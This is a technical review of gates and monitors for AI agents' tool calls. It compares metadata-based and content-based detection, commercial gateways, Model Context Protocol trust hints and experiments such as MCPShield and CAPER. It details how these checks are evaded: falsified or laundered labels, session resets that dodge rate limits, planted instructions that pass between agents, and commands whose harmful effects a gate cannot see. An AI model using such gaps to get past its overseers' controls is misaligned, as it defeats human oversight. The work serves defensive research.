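Even better tools would be limited if they looked only at behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains why for the related task of finding unapproved agents on company laptops. An agent might repeatedly contact a model provider and run commands, while an ordinary script does the same with a website that distributes software. A detector that sees only the running processes and the number and timing of connections has to flag both or neither. The paper calls such pairs "behavioural twins". Real pairs are rarely identical, and finer timing might separate some of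 them, but the paper's simpler solution is to look up which service the program is contacting. That is also metadata, so it would not help with the accountant's two emails, whose metadata is the same.

### System calls with and without their arguments

Host monitors run on the computer itself, where network encryption is less of an obstacle. Many watch system calls, such as those for opening a file or sending data. Like a tool call, a system call has a name and arguments, so it is useful to compare detectors that use the names with detectors that use the arguments.

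Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, examined what a monitor could detect from the names of system calls alone. They recorded which calls followed which within a short window while a program ran normally, then counted the unfamiliar pairs in new runs. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight made 4 of the 18 pairs unfamiliar.

Forrest and colleagues mainly tested sendmail, a program that delivers email. It made more than 1.5 million system calls while handling 112 test messages, but these contained only about 1,500 different pairs of calls, and hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Four kinds of successful attack, three on sendmail and one on a printing program, stood out because between 0.3% and 4.2% of their pairs were unfamiliar. The researchers did not measure a false-positive rate, because they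 kept adding patterns from normal messages until none were unfamiliar. They also predicted that their method would miss attacks in which the program makes only its usual calls, and intruders who use someone else's account.

Ten years later, *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) cited research showing that harmful programs can act through sequences of calls that legitimate programs also produce. Its detector ignored the order of the calls and examined their arguments. For each program and type of call, it learned what normal values look like, such as the usual length of file names and the mix of characters in them. On recorded data from 1999, it found all 25 attacks and raised 39 false alarms, while the 1996 method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. On the research group's own email server, the new detector checked almost 500,000 calls in five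 days and raised 15 false alarms.

This is good evidence that arguments help, but only against a narrow set of attacks. All 25 exploited the same kind of programming error, in just four programs, and Mutz and colleagues chose what to measure after studying known attacks. They also excluded cases in which someone obtains secret information because an administrator set the permissions wrongly. Their detector could not detect these leaks because, like the salary email, they happen through "normal" but unintended use of the system.

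Examining arguments can also take much more computation. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) describes one detector that got better results by using them but needed about ten times as much computation.

More recent research uses arguments to connect system calls. In *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that many of the most widely used test collections still contain only the calls' names. They built a collection that includes arguments, with 1,309 harmless samples and 329 malicious ones. Because calls from different processes normally arrive mixed together, the researchers grouped them by the file, connection or other resource each call acted on. Grouping improved results in 86 of 112 comparisons across four standard classifiers. Their full system missed 0.8% of the malicious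 samples and flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. They did not test that system with and without arguments, so how much the arguments contributed to its accuracy is unknown. But the grouping needs only each file's identity, so it can be done without reading the text inside.

### Data leaving by approved routes

Much like an action gate, data loss prevention (DLP) tools control whether a file, email or upload may leave an organisation. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods and the defences against them, describes these tools in its entry *Data Loss Prevention* (2021). They search files for patterns such as credit card numbers, tag the files that match, and then monitor or block their movement.

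Once a file has a label, a rule can act on the label without opening the file. Other rules depend on the destination, such as a list of approved websites, or on the type of file. In the accountant example, a destination rule would allow both emails, and a file-type rule would treat them alike if both attachments were spreadsheets. A label rule would stop the salaries if that copy of the file had the right label, but a person or a scanner has to read the file first to label it. Scanning the attachment as it leaves might not separate the two emails either, because a search for bank account numbers would probably flag the invoices too. Invoices usually give the account to pay into.

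Destination rules are weakest when data leaves through a service the organisation already uses. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020, last updated May 2026) lists 16 hacking groups, campaigns and programs linked to this method. The services include cloud storage, file sharing, messaging, email, business software and an AI assistant. Computers on the network often contact such services already, firewall rules may permit the traffic, and the services' own encryption hides the data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1567 Exfiltration Over Web Service* describes how DLP tools can block uploads using a list of allowed and forbidden sites. But a list of sites cannot distinguish an employee's upload to an approved service from an intruder's. ATT&CK does not record how often DLP tools stop such leaks, so it gives no error rate for either kind of rule.

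Content scanners are limited too, because they depend on the form of the data. MITRE ATT&CK describes data loss prevention (DLP) as able to detect sensitive data "that is unencrypted". A search for card numbers finds nothing in an encrypted file, and other format changes can also hide the numbers.

Metadata may do better here. A rule can refuse any attachment the scanner can't open, but it would also refuse a password-protected payroll file that the accountant is supposed to receive. MITRE ATT&CK recommends watching for programs that rarely use the network but suddenly send a lot of data, and for uploads much larger than usual. Encryption does not hide these signs, but one salary file of ordinary size would not produce them.

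### Where AI agents differ

An action gate has some advantages over these older controls. It can receive the tool's name, the arguments and the destination before encryption, and its designers can give it the user's instruction. The company running the agent can limit the agent's tools. But the older controls succeeded under conditions that agents often don't meet.

Anderson and colleagues could detect malware because it was different software from the company's own programs. An agent that has read a malicious web page is still the same program, using the same account and connection. The main threat Sohail describes is such an agent sending company data out through ordinary tool calls. Its traffic has the same structure as that of an agent doing its job, so recognising the software does not help to judge the request.

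The 1996 method relied on repetition. A conventional program's code is mostly fixed, so it makes system calls in a limited number of orders. An agent composes each request in response to instructions in ordinary language. If its owner asks for something new, the agent may use its tools in an order that is missing from the detector's training data, and the detector would flag it. Training on more varied activity would reduce these false alarms, but harmful sequences would also be more likely to look familiar. The problem should be smaller for an agent with a narrow job. One that only sends monthly invoices might be nearly as regular as sendmail.

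The name of a tool can also carry less information than a system call's name. Unix had about 180 system calls when Forrest and colleagues wrote, and many do one limited thing, such as opening a file. An agent may have a single tool that runs any command. A metadata-only gate then receives the same name whether the command lists the files in a folder or deletes them.

The timing also differs. Forrest and colleagues analysed their recordings after the programs had run, and Anderson and colleagues' classifier used up to 50 packets from a connection. A gate that has to act before an email leaves cannot wait for a suspicious pattern to build up, and often has only the current request and the history up to that point.

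Reading the arguments helps less if the detector only checks whether they look unusual. The detector that Mutz and colleagues built relies on harmful values differing from normal ones, for instance because a file name is several hundred characters long. Emails have no standard length or structure, and a harmful one can be as well written as a harmless one. To catch it, a reviewer has to understand the text and know whether the user wanted it sent, which none of these detectors was built to do. Agents also routinely summarise, translate and reword text, so an agent could send the salaries as a paragraph of prose without trying to hide them, and a DLP rule that searches for a table of account numbers would find no match.

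## Who writes the labels a gate reads, and how they come to be wrong

A gate can correctly apply a rule about metadata and still allow the wrong email if the metadata is false. How far the gate can rely on a field depends on who wrote it. A system-set field comes from a component that the agent cannot influence, such as the login service that confirms a user's identity. An agent-set field comes from the agent or from a tool, so it may contain a mistake or a deliberate falsehood.

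Product documentation and the Model Context Protocol specification show which fields current gates read and where those fields come from. These documents describe what the designers intended but rarely measure how well the gates work. For example, Microsoft reported in an April 2026 post that agents protected only by written safety instructions had a violation rate of 26.67% when tested on 45 adversarial and 15 valid prompts. This result supports having a gate, but the post gives no error rate for Microsoft's own gate.

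### What commercial gates read

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its remote tools. Since March 2026, any customer's security team has been able to write rules for it without changing the agent, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists what a basic rule can refer to: the caller, the tool, the gateway and the tool's inputs.

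AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop with a rule that permits a discount for "Platinum" customers who order at least 50 items, except on certain products. The customer's tier comes from an identity token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity and the product types come from the model's tool call.

The gate reliably rejects any input outside the allowed values, but it can't tell whether an allowed value is true. How much this matters depends on what the tool does with the input. In another of AWS's examples, two rules together allow a refund only if it is below $500 and the order is no more than 90 days old. The model supplies both the amount and the order date as tool inputs. If it writes the wrong amount, the tool pays that amount, so the limit still holds. If it writes the wrong date, an old order passes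 as a recent one unless the tool checks the real date. A gate should get fields like the date, which describe the action but don't determine it, from a source other than the agent, such as the shop's sales records.

AWS also analyses rules mathematically before they take effect. The analysis would catch a rule that permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. But it tests only the logic of the rules, so it would not flag the refund rule.

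In June 2026, AWS added content checks to its rules, so a rule can now depend on whether a scanner finds sensitive information (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Rules can also refer to earlier calls in the same session. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a single rule can combine the caller, the inputs, a content score and the session's history. Whether the product judges requests by metadata alone or also by content therefore depends on the rules each customer writes.

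Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* distinguishes request-based policies, which rely on headers, from content-based policies, which also inspect the body of the message. Request-based rules can still use the tool's name from inside a Model Context Protocol message, because Google's gateway opens each message to find it. Google recommends using both kinds of policy. According to Google Cloud's *Authorization policy overview*, a custom request-based check runs first, and if it refuses a request, nothing goes on to inspect the content. The invoice email and the salary email would both pass the request-based check, so only the content-based check could tell them apart.

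Google's sample configuration sends its content scanner only traffic whose header describes it as text or JSON, a common data format. Google recommends such filters to keep irrelevant traffic away from the scanner, but with them, which content the scanner reads depends on metadata.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that was still in preview in April 2026. It checks a tool's description before the agent sees it, each call before it runs, and each response before the agent reads it. It also gives every agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score between 0 and 1,000, which falls when the agent violates a rule. The score reflects the agent's past behavior, so it is weak evidence about a new request. An agent that had sent invoices correctly for months would still have a high score when it read a malicious invoice.

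### A rule for the accountant's email

AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. The owner of the small firm could adapt it for email:

> Allow the agent to send an email if the signed-in user is the owner, the recipient is the accountant, and the owner has approved an email to the same recipient with the same file name within the past hour. Refuse all other emails.

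The login service supplies the user's identity, and the gateway's own history supplies the approval. The model writes the recipient and the file name, but these inputs determine where the email goes and which file the tool attaches, so the model can't misstate them without changing the email. The rule would stop an email to a stranger, or one with a file called "salaries" attached if the owner had approved one called "March invoices".

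The gate would not stop the salaries if somebody had saved them under the approved name. Every field it checks would be correct, but the owner had particular contents in mind when approving the name. The firm could partly fix this by recording a fingerprint of the file at approval, which is a short code that software computes from the contents. The gate could then detect a later swap without interpreting the file. A fingerprint doesn't help if the owner approved the wrong file without opening it.

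The approval also needs a trustworthy source. In AWS's example, an earlier tool call returns the approval and the gateway records it. That record is system-set if the tool asked the owner, but it would be agent-set if the agent could make the tool return "approved" without asking anyone, however carefully the gateway stored it.

### Who writes each field

The table gives the usual author of each field. Fields that a tool writes count as agent-set because a gate has no more reason to trust an unknown tool than to trust the agent.

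| Field | Usual author | System-set or agent-set |
|---|---|---|
| Caller identity | Login service or certificate issuer | System-set |
| Token scope (what a credential permits) | The service that issues the credential | System-set |
| Tool name | The model, choosing from the tools on offer | Agent-set, but the gate can check it against a register |
| Tool self-description | The tool's developer | Agent-set |
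| Destination | The model, as an argument | Agent-set, unless the operator fixes it in advance |
| Sensitivity label | An independent person or scanner, or the tool that supplies the data | System-set from the person or scanner, agent-set from the tool |
| Stated purpose | The agent | Agent-set, unless the system copies it from the user's instruction |
| Approval record | The approval service and the gateway's history | System-set, if the agent cannot produce an approval itself |

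Copying a field into a header doesn't change who wrote it. Servers check that the Model Context Protocol's headers match the message body, but both copies may come from the model. The proposal that introduced the headers therefore forbids gateways to treat them as trusted input for security decisions. For example, if a header contains a customer number, the gateway or server still has to verify that the signed-in user may access that customer's data. Older versions of the protocol don't require the copies to match, and the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) advises gateways that enforce rules on these headers to refuse requests that use those versions.

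Labels mislead gates in two ways. In mislabelling, a field is false. In laundering, a request passes through a trusted tool, account, destination or agent so that its metadata looks permitted. Every field may still be accurate. A better source for the field can fix mislabelling, but laundering is harder to fix because the gate needs information that its fields don't contain.

### Tools and agents that describe themselves

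The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. An application might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only and show a warning for one marked destructive.

The protocol doesn't ensure that the hints are true. A server can claim that a tool is read-only and then delete the user's files, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote in March. When they first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use information that it knew it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling everything a hint and letting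 each application decide how much weight to give it. The current specification requires applications to consider the hints untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

If a developer leaves the hints out, the protocol's default is to assume that the tool makes changes, that these may be destructive, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that the tool interacts with outside systems. Many servers omit the hints, so a gate that follows the defaults will have more false positives because it treats some harmless tools as dangerous. Ignoring the defaults would avoid this but lose the protection they offer.

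Some commercial gates can act on the hints. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* shows that a rule can allow or refuse a call based on any of the four hints, for tools on servers that the customer has registered. Relying on the hints is reasonable if the customer runs the server or has tested the tool, but registering a server does not make its hints true. Microsoft's toolkit scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate other tools. Such a scan would not detect a false "read-only" hint.

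The protocol's maintainers recommend using hints as one input among several. If an organisation needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, they advise network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends reviewing each tool and listing it in a register with a fixed version, a data classification and a date for the next review. The organisation's own description then replaces the developer's, which turns an agent-set field into a system-set one. The fixed version guards against updates that change what the tool does.

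Sensitivity labels may soon raise the same question. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted an extension of the protocol that adds trust and sensitivity annotations. It was one of five such proposals open in March 2026. A gate could detect from such a label that a file contains salaries, without opening the file. But if the label comes from the server that supplied the file, it is only as reliable as that server.

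An agent can also state the purpose of its own request. Microsoft is exploring a feature in which an agent would declare its plan in advance, so that the toolkit could check the plan before anything runs. Comparing later calls with that plan could catch an agent that declares it will send invoices and then starts deleting records. It would not catch an agent that has confused two files called "March", because the agent would declare that it was sending the invoices and then attach the salaries. An agent misled by planted text could also state an acceptable purpose for an unacceptable action. Checking actions against a declared purpose prevented hardly any violations in the calendar experiment by Pandey and colleagues.

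### Credentials that hide the requester

A credential identifies an account, but several people or programs may use it. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns that if a system does not pass on the user's identity, every call runs with the agent's permissions. Suppose a trainee at the firm, who is not allowed to read the payroll file, asks the agent for it. The file store receives a request from the agent, which is allowed to read the file, with no sign that the trainee asked for it. The caller field is accurate, but it names the deputy (the agent) instead of the trainee, as in Hardy's compiler case.

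The Model Context Protocol forbids the obvious repair, which is for each service to forward the user's own token, the electronic pass the user received at login. A token is meant for a particular service, and the protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains what can go wrong when a server accepts a token meant for another service and passes it on. The next service's logs may name the wrong requester, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Limits and monitoring that depend on knowing which service a token was meant for may stop working. Someone with a stolen token could also take data out through the server.

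The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server, and to use a separate token for any other service it calls. A server can follow both this rule and AWS's advice to pass on the user's identity if the new token also identifies the user. A new token that named only the server would satisfy the protocol's rule but would not identify the trainee.

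Consent can be misapplied in a similar way. Some servers connect many applications to an outside service under the same identity. Once a user has agreed to that identity, the service may not ask again when a different application makes the request. The protocol requires such servers to get the user's consent for each application separately.

These rules make the caller field more informative, but they can't show that a token was stolen. The protocol's guidance says that requests made with a stolen token "appear legitimate" to the service that receives them. It recommends tokens that expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use one.

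### Approved destinations with other users

According to Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, Google's gateway matches registered destinations by their exact hostname, the part of a web address that names the site. This stops requests to sites with similar names. But intruders can use the same file-sharing service as the firm, and the hostname doesn't identify which account will receive the file.

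For sites that a customer has not registered, Google's rules can also check the path, the part of the address after the hostname. This helps if the path identifies the receiving account, but if the account appears only in the credential or the message body, a rule about the address can't distinguish the firm's account from an outsider's.

A gate can also check where the agent got a destination. A sample rule from AWS permits a money transfer only to an account the agent looked up earlier in the same session. This prevents the agent from paying an account number it made up, which is a risk with language models. It doesn't establish that the account is the one the user meant, because a successful lookup shows only that the account exists.

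### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

A request can also look harmless because the harm is spread over several calls. The protocol's maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can be led to leak private data if it can read that data, reads material from strangers, and can send messages outside. Each of these abilities may be legitimate. The maintainers point out that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on the other tools in the session. A gate can't detect this risk from the labels on individual tools unless it combines them.

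The accountant's agent has all three abilities: it can open the payroll file, read invoices that other companies wrote, and send email. A gate that blocked any session from combining them would prevent this kind of leak, but also stop the owner's invoice email. Asking the owner to approve the last step is less disruptive, though the owner then has to notice what is in the attachment.

Microsoft says its toolkit does not yet connect individually permitted calls that together form a harmful sequence. AWS's newer rules can do some of this over a period of up to 24 hours. They can require one action to come before another, count how often an action occurs, or keep a running total.

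Even a running total depends on adding up the right events. InfoQ (2026) describes an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished. Each time, a rule that adds up completed transfers counts none of them, but adding up requests instead would include all three.

The total also depends on a label, the session identifier. AWS's gateway keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the identifier. AWS acknowledges that a new session starts a new count, so a caller limited to ten emails per session can send more by starting another session. If the operator's own software creates the identifier and the agent can't change it, the agent can't reset the count. A gate could also count by verified user. For shopping carts and other records that last across several calls, the Model Context Protocol similarly recommends that servers tie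 each record to a user identity taken from a verified token and never accept knowledge of the record's number as proof of identity.

### Instructions that pass between agents

Suppose the firm has one agent that processes incoming invoices and another that sends email. An invoice contains a planted sentence asking for the salary file, and the invoice agent passes the request to the email agent as part of its work. The request comes from a known agent, in a session that the owner started. If the email agent's gate checks only the sender's identity and permissions, the request looks the same as one that began with the owner.

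The underlying weakness is that a language model processes instructions and other text in the same form. AWS gives this as a reason to treat the model as an untrusted component. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are inherently easy to confuse about whose orders they are following, and that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. It advised them to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement. A gate with fixed rules is one such safeguard, but in this example its rules would need a field that shows where the instruction came from.

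Current products carry part of that information. AWS's gateway passes a token along a chain of its own components so its rules can connect an agent's actions across a session. If the chain includes another company's component, that component has to forward the token. The rules also do not work across different AWS accounts or regions. *MCP authorization patterns*, an article by AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has identified the related challenge of tying an agent's actions to the person who originally requested them.

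Solving that problem would help in the trainee's case, because the trainee's identity would reach the file store. It would not be enough in the case of the planted sentence, because the owner did start the session. The email agent's gate would also need an origin label showing that the request came from an invoice, and the invoice agent must not be able to remove that label when it passes the request on.

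## Experiments that remove content or hold metadata fixed

The older controls were built for other kinds of traffic, so their error rates are only a rough guide to how well an action gate would judge an AI agent's requests. Two studies test this on agents' tool calls. In *MCPShield*, Zavrak (2026) removed content from a detector's input and measured how much worse it performed. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the request and the command the same and changed only what the command did.

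### Detecting tampering with and without content

Zavrak trained detectors to tell whether someone had tampered with an agent's session, the series of tool calls the agent makes for one task. The main data came from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), an existing benchmark with 80 tasks, such as checking a calendar for events in a given hour. Fu, Yuan and Wang attacked these tasks by replacing a tool's input, its output, or both. Zavrak used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones.

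For each call, the metadata detectors received the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments. The hash is a number between 0 and 9,999 computed from the arguments. Identical arguments always give the same number, but changing one character usually gives an unrelated one. A detector can therefore tell from a repeated hash that the same arguments have probably appeared before, but not what they mean.

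The content detectors received text embeddings of the arguments and the response, each covering at most the first 512 characters. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 384, that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

To test the detectors on unseen tasks, Zavrak put 70% of the tasks in the training data, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. Zavrak then repeated the comparison with sessions divided at random, so that sessions from one task could appear in both training and testing. The same type of neural network produced all four of these AUROCs:

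| Input to the detector | Unseen tasks | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

Content helped a great deal on unseen tasks. The best content detector, which combined many decision trees, reached 0.975, but Zavrak tested tree-based methods only on content, so the fair comparison is between 0.64 without content and 0.89 with it.

The random split raised the metadata result to 0.90 because the detector could memorise tasks instead of recognising attacks. Different tasks use different tools, so the tool names often identify the task. Identifying the task probably helped because of how Fu and colleagues built their attacks. They wrote attack text for the input and the output of each tool and then combined these attacks, so a task with *n* tools could produce up to 2^(2*n*) − 1 attacked sessions, which is 3 for one tool and 63 for three. Each task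 had only about eight harmless sessions, one for each model that ran it. A detector that recognised a three-tool task could therefore label all its sessions "attacked" and usually be right. It could not do this for an unseen task, although it might still have learned that attacks are more common in sessions with many tools.

Separating the tasks left some overlap between training and testing, because Fu and colleagues reused 58 groups of attack templates, two for each of 29 tools, across the 80 tasks. A content detector could therefore be tested on attack text familiar from training, placed in a new task. Its AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence that it can detect known attacks in new tasks than that it can detect new attacks.

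Much of the advantage of content probably also came from evidence that arrives too late for a gate. In 93% of the attacked sessions, the attack changed a tool's response, which exists only after the tool has run. In one test round that Zavrak broke down by type of attack, a content detector found 458 of 527 attacked sessions when the attack had changed both the arguments and the response. It found 21 of 57 when the attack had changed only the arguments, which a gate would have before the call. Zavrak's explanation for the lower rate is that replacing one file path with another barely changes the embedding.

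False alarms would be a problem too. The best detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. Attacked sessions outnumbered harmless ones six to one in Zavrak's data, but if attacks affected one session in 100, only about one flagged session in nine would be a real attack at those rates.

### Results on a second dataset

Content detectors did much worse on another dataset, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Its creators used language models to generate 1,000 agent sessions, about half of them unsafe, and had people check the labels. The dataset includes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios. In some safe versions, the agent meets the same risk but resists it or handles it correctly, so suspicious text in a session doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong.

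Zavrak's best content detector had an AUROC of 0.784 on these sessions. It found 61% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 21% of the safe ones. The sessions typically had only two or three tool calls, and the detector did not receive the user's request or the agent's messages.

GPT-5.4 still made many errors when Li and colleagues gave it complete sessions. It found 87% of the unsafe ones, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Stronger models have come out since then and might do better.

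Zavrak gives no metadata-only result for this dataset, so it can't confirm the gap between metadata and content. In a further test that mixed both datasets with harmless sessions from a third source, the best content detector reached 0.986, but Zavrak cautions that the detectors may have learned to recognise a session's source.

### Why 0.64 is not a constant of nature

The 0.64 figure comes from one collection of attacks and three metadata fields. These attacks mostly replaced text in calls the agent was making anyway, so the choice and order of tools stayed largely the same. A metadata detector would have had more evidence if the attacks had made agents call unusual tools or contact new addresses.

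Even these attacks may have left more evidence in the metadata than the detectors could use. According to Fu and colleagues, agents skipped at least one required tool in 76% of attacked runs, compared with 25% of ordinary runs. The attacked and ordinary runs had different mixes of tasks and models, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. A detector with a list of the tools each task required could have checked for skipped ones, but Zavrak's detectors had no such list.

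They also lacked most of the fields that a real gate might use, including the caller's identity, the destination as a separate field, the permissions, the time and an origin label. An origin label might have exposed some of the tampering directly if the system had recorded that a value came from neither the user nor the expected tool.

The metadata result is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across Zavrak's three rounds of testing, which had about 16 tasks each. With a training method that first learned from harmless sessions alone, the same three fields gave an AUROC of only 0.51, about chance. Published metadata results on this dataset therefore range from 0.51 to 0.90, depending on the training method and how the sessions were split.

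The data may have favoured content detectors because all the attacked sessions came from a single model, GLM-4-Flash, whereas the harmless ones came from eight models. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify GLM-4-Flash among the harmless sessions, but a content detector might still have recognised its writing style. The data included too few harmless sessions from that model to test this.

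The label "attacked" also doesn't mean "harmful", because attacks succeeded in about 73% of cases on average and sessions with failed attempts still got the label. The detectors needed the complete session, so they could support a later audit but could not have stopped a call.

### One command with two effects

Zavrak's harmful and harmless sessions could differ in their metadata. Wu and colleagues wanted both the request and the command to be identical within each pair.

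In their opening example, a user asks a programming agent to remove a project's old build files, the files produced when software turns source code into a program, and then build the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command for this job. `make` follows instructions in a file called a Makefile, and its "clean" instructions normally delete the old build files. In one project they delete only the build folder, but in another they also delete the source code and the project's recorded history.

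The `make` command is identical in both projects, so a gate that reads all of it, along with the user's request, still can't tell in which project it would delete the source code. The harm is in a file that the command uses but the agent's request does not include, whereas a gate could find the harm in the salary email by opening the attachment.

Similar problems have occurred outside the laboratory. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including security flaws that had not yet caused harm. In 52 of the reports, one cause was a filter that judged the text of a command instead of its effect. Such filters fail because different commands can have the same effect, and the same command can have different effects.

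Wu and colleagues adapted 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had created. Each project has an ordinary request, such as deploying the project by running a particular tool, and comes in a harmful and a safe version. In the harmful version, the tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. In the safe version, the tool only does its job. The request, the command and all the other files are identical in both versions.

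The researchers packaged the tools in four ways: as a readable script, as a Makefile that calls a script, as a longer chain of scripts, and as a compiled program with its source code removed. This produced 102 harmful tasks, each with a safe twin. They ran every tool to confirm that the harmful ones did damage and the twins did not. They also showed two language models the complete code and the resulting file changes, and both models judged every case correctly across a total of 1,224 trials, so a reviewer with all the facts could tell each harmful task from its safe twin.

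### Running a command before approving it

Wu and colleagues' gate, CAPER, runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the project. When the agent proposes a command, CAPER saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command there with the network off. It records the system calls and withholds the output from the agent.

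CAPER then condenses the recording into a report of the command's effects. The report lists files that the command created, changed or deleted, and includes the changed text if the file is small. It also lists screen output, attempts to connect to other computers, and reads of files that hold passwords or are otherwise protected. If a process read a file before producing output or trying to connect, the report lists the possible link. The median size fell from 62.5 kilobytes for the raw recordings to 0.9 kilobytes for the reports.

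A language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request and the earlier conversation. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one task, the user asked for a database migration, a change to how the database is organised, but the tool also deleted three tables. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because the user would lose data and had no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran the migration script without the harmful step. Claude Code auto mode, the gate built into Anthropic's programming agent, had let the original command run.

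The table below gives the results on all 102 pairs. CARE uses fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a language model. The three gates listed after CARE are models that assess requests for safety.

| Gate | Harmful command blocked | Safe twin blocked | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmful tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% |
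| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% | 18.6% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode, with a substituted classifier | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| CAPER | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

Every existing gate blocked harmful commands about as often as the matched safe commands, as theory predicts for cases that a gate cannot distinguish.

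Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier model with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and ran the agent on another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, so the result for auto mode is not an error rate for Anthropic's product as sold. The comparison between the gates is fairer, because CAPER inside Claude Code used the same two models. Replacing auto mode with CAPER reduced the share of harmful tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. CAPER's approver also received the results of earlier tool calls, which auto mode withholds from its classifier, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the reduction came from the effects report.

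The share of tasks ending in harm is also different from a false-negative rate, because an agent might inspect a tool and decide not to run it, or find a safer method after a refusal. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no gate, possibly because it often stopped the agent from inspecting a tool before running it. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all the commands it judged in this test but few of the harmful ones.

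CAPER's advantage was smaller on *SABER* (2026), a broader benchmark of programming tasks. Wu and colleagues used 682 of its tasks, in which harm could come from planted instructions, the agent's own mistakes, or a request that was dangerous in that project. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a gate, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER. These rates use scoring that the researchers corrected after finding that the benchmark counted some harmless actions as harmful. Under the original scoring, the rates were 16.0% for auto mode and 9.0% for CAPER, so the correction does not explain the advantage.

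These tasks have no twins, so they can't be used to measure a false-positive rate, but CAPER was much more restrictive on them than its 1.0% rate on the twins would suggest. It blocked 24% of all commands and at least one command in 79% of tasks. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% without a gate to 48.6% with CAPER. Some of the blocked commands were certainly harmful, but the rate on the twins is not a reliable estimate of CAPER's false-positive rate in ordinary work.

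### Reading a request and knowing its effect

Wu and colleagues gave the same approver model different amounts of evidence to find out which information mattered. The "full dialogue" in this table contains the user's request, the command and the earlier steps, including shortened tool outputs.

| Evidence given to the approver | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
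| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver saw only the command, it mostly judged it by its appearance. It blocked every harmless twin that ran a script or a compiled program directly, but only 3 of the 52 that used `make`. Showing the approver the full dialogue reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked more of the twins. Some of the improvement may be real, because an agent sometimes opens a tool's code before running it, and the dialogue then includes what it found. But an approver that blocks three-fifths of harmless commands would be hard to work with.

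Both results changed when the approver saw the observed effects as well as the command. One harmful task in 102 ended in harm, and the approver blocked none of the twins. It no longer had to infer what the tool would do.

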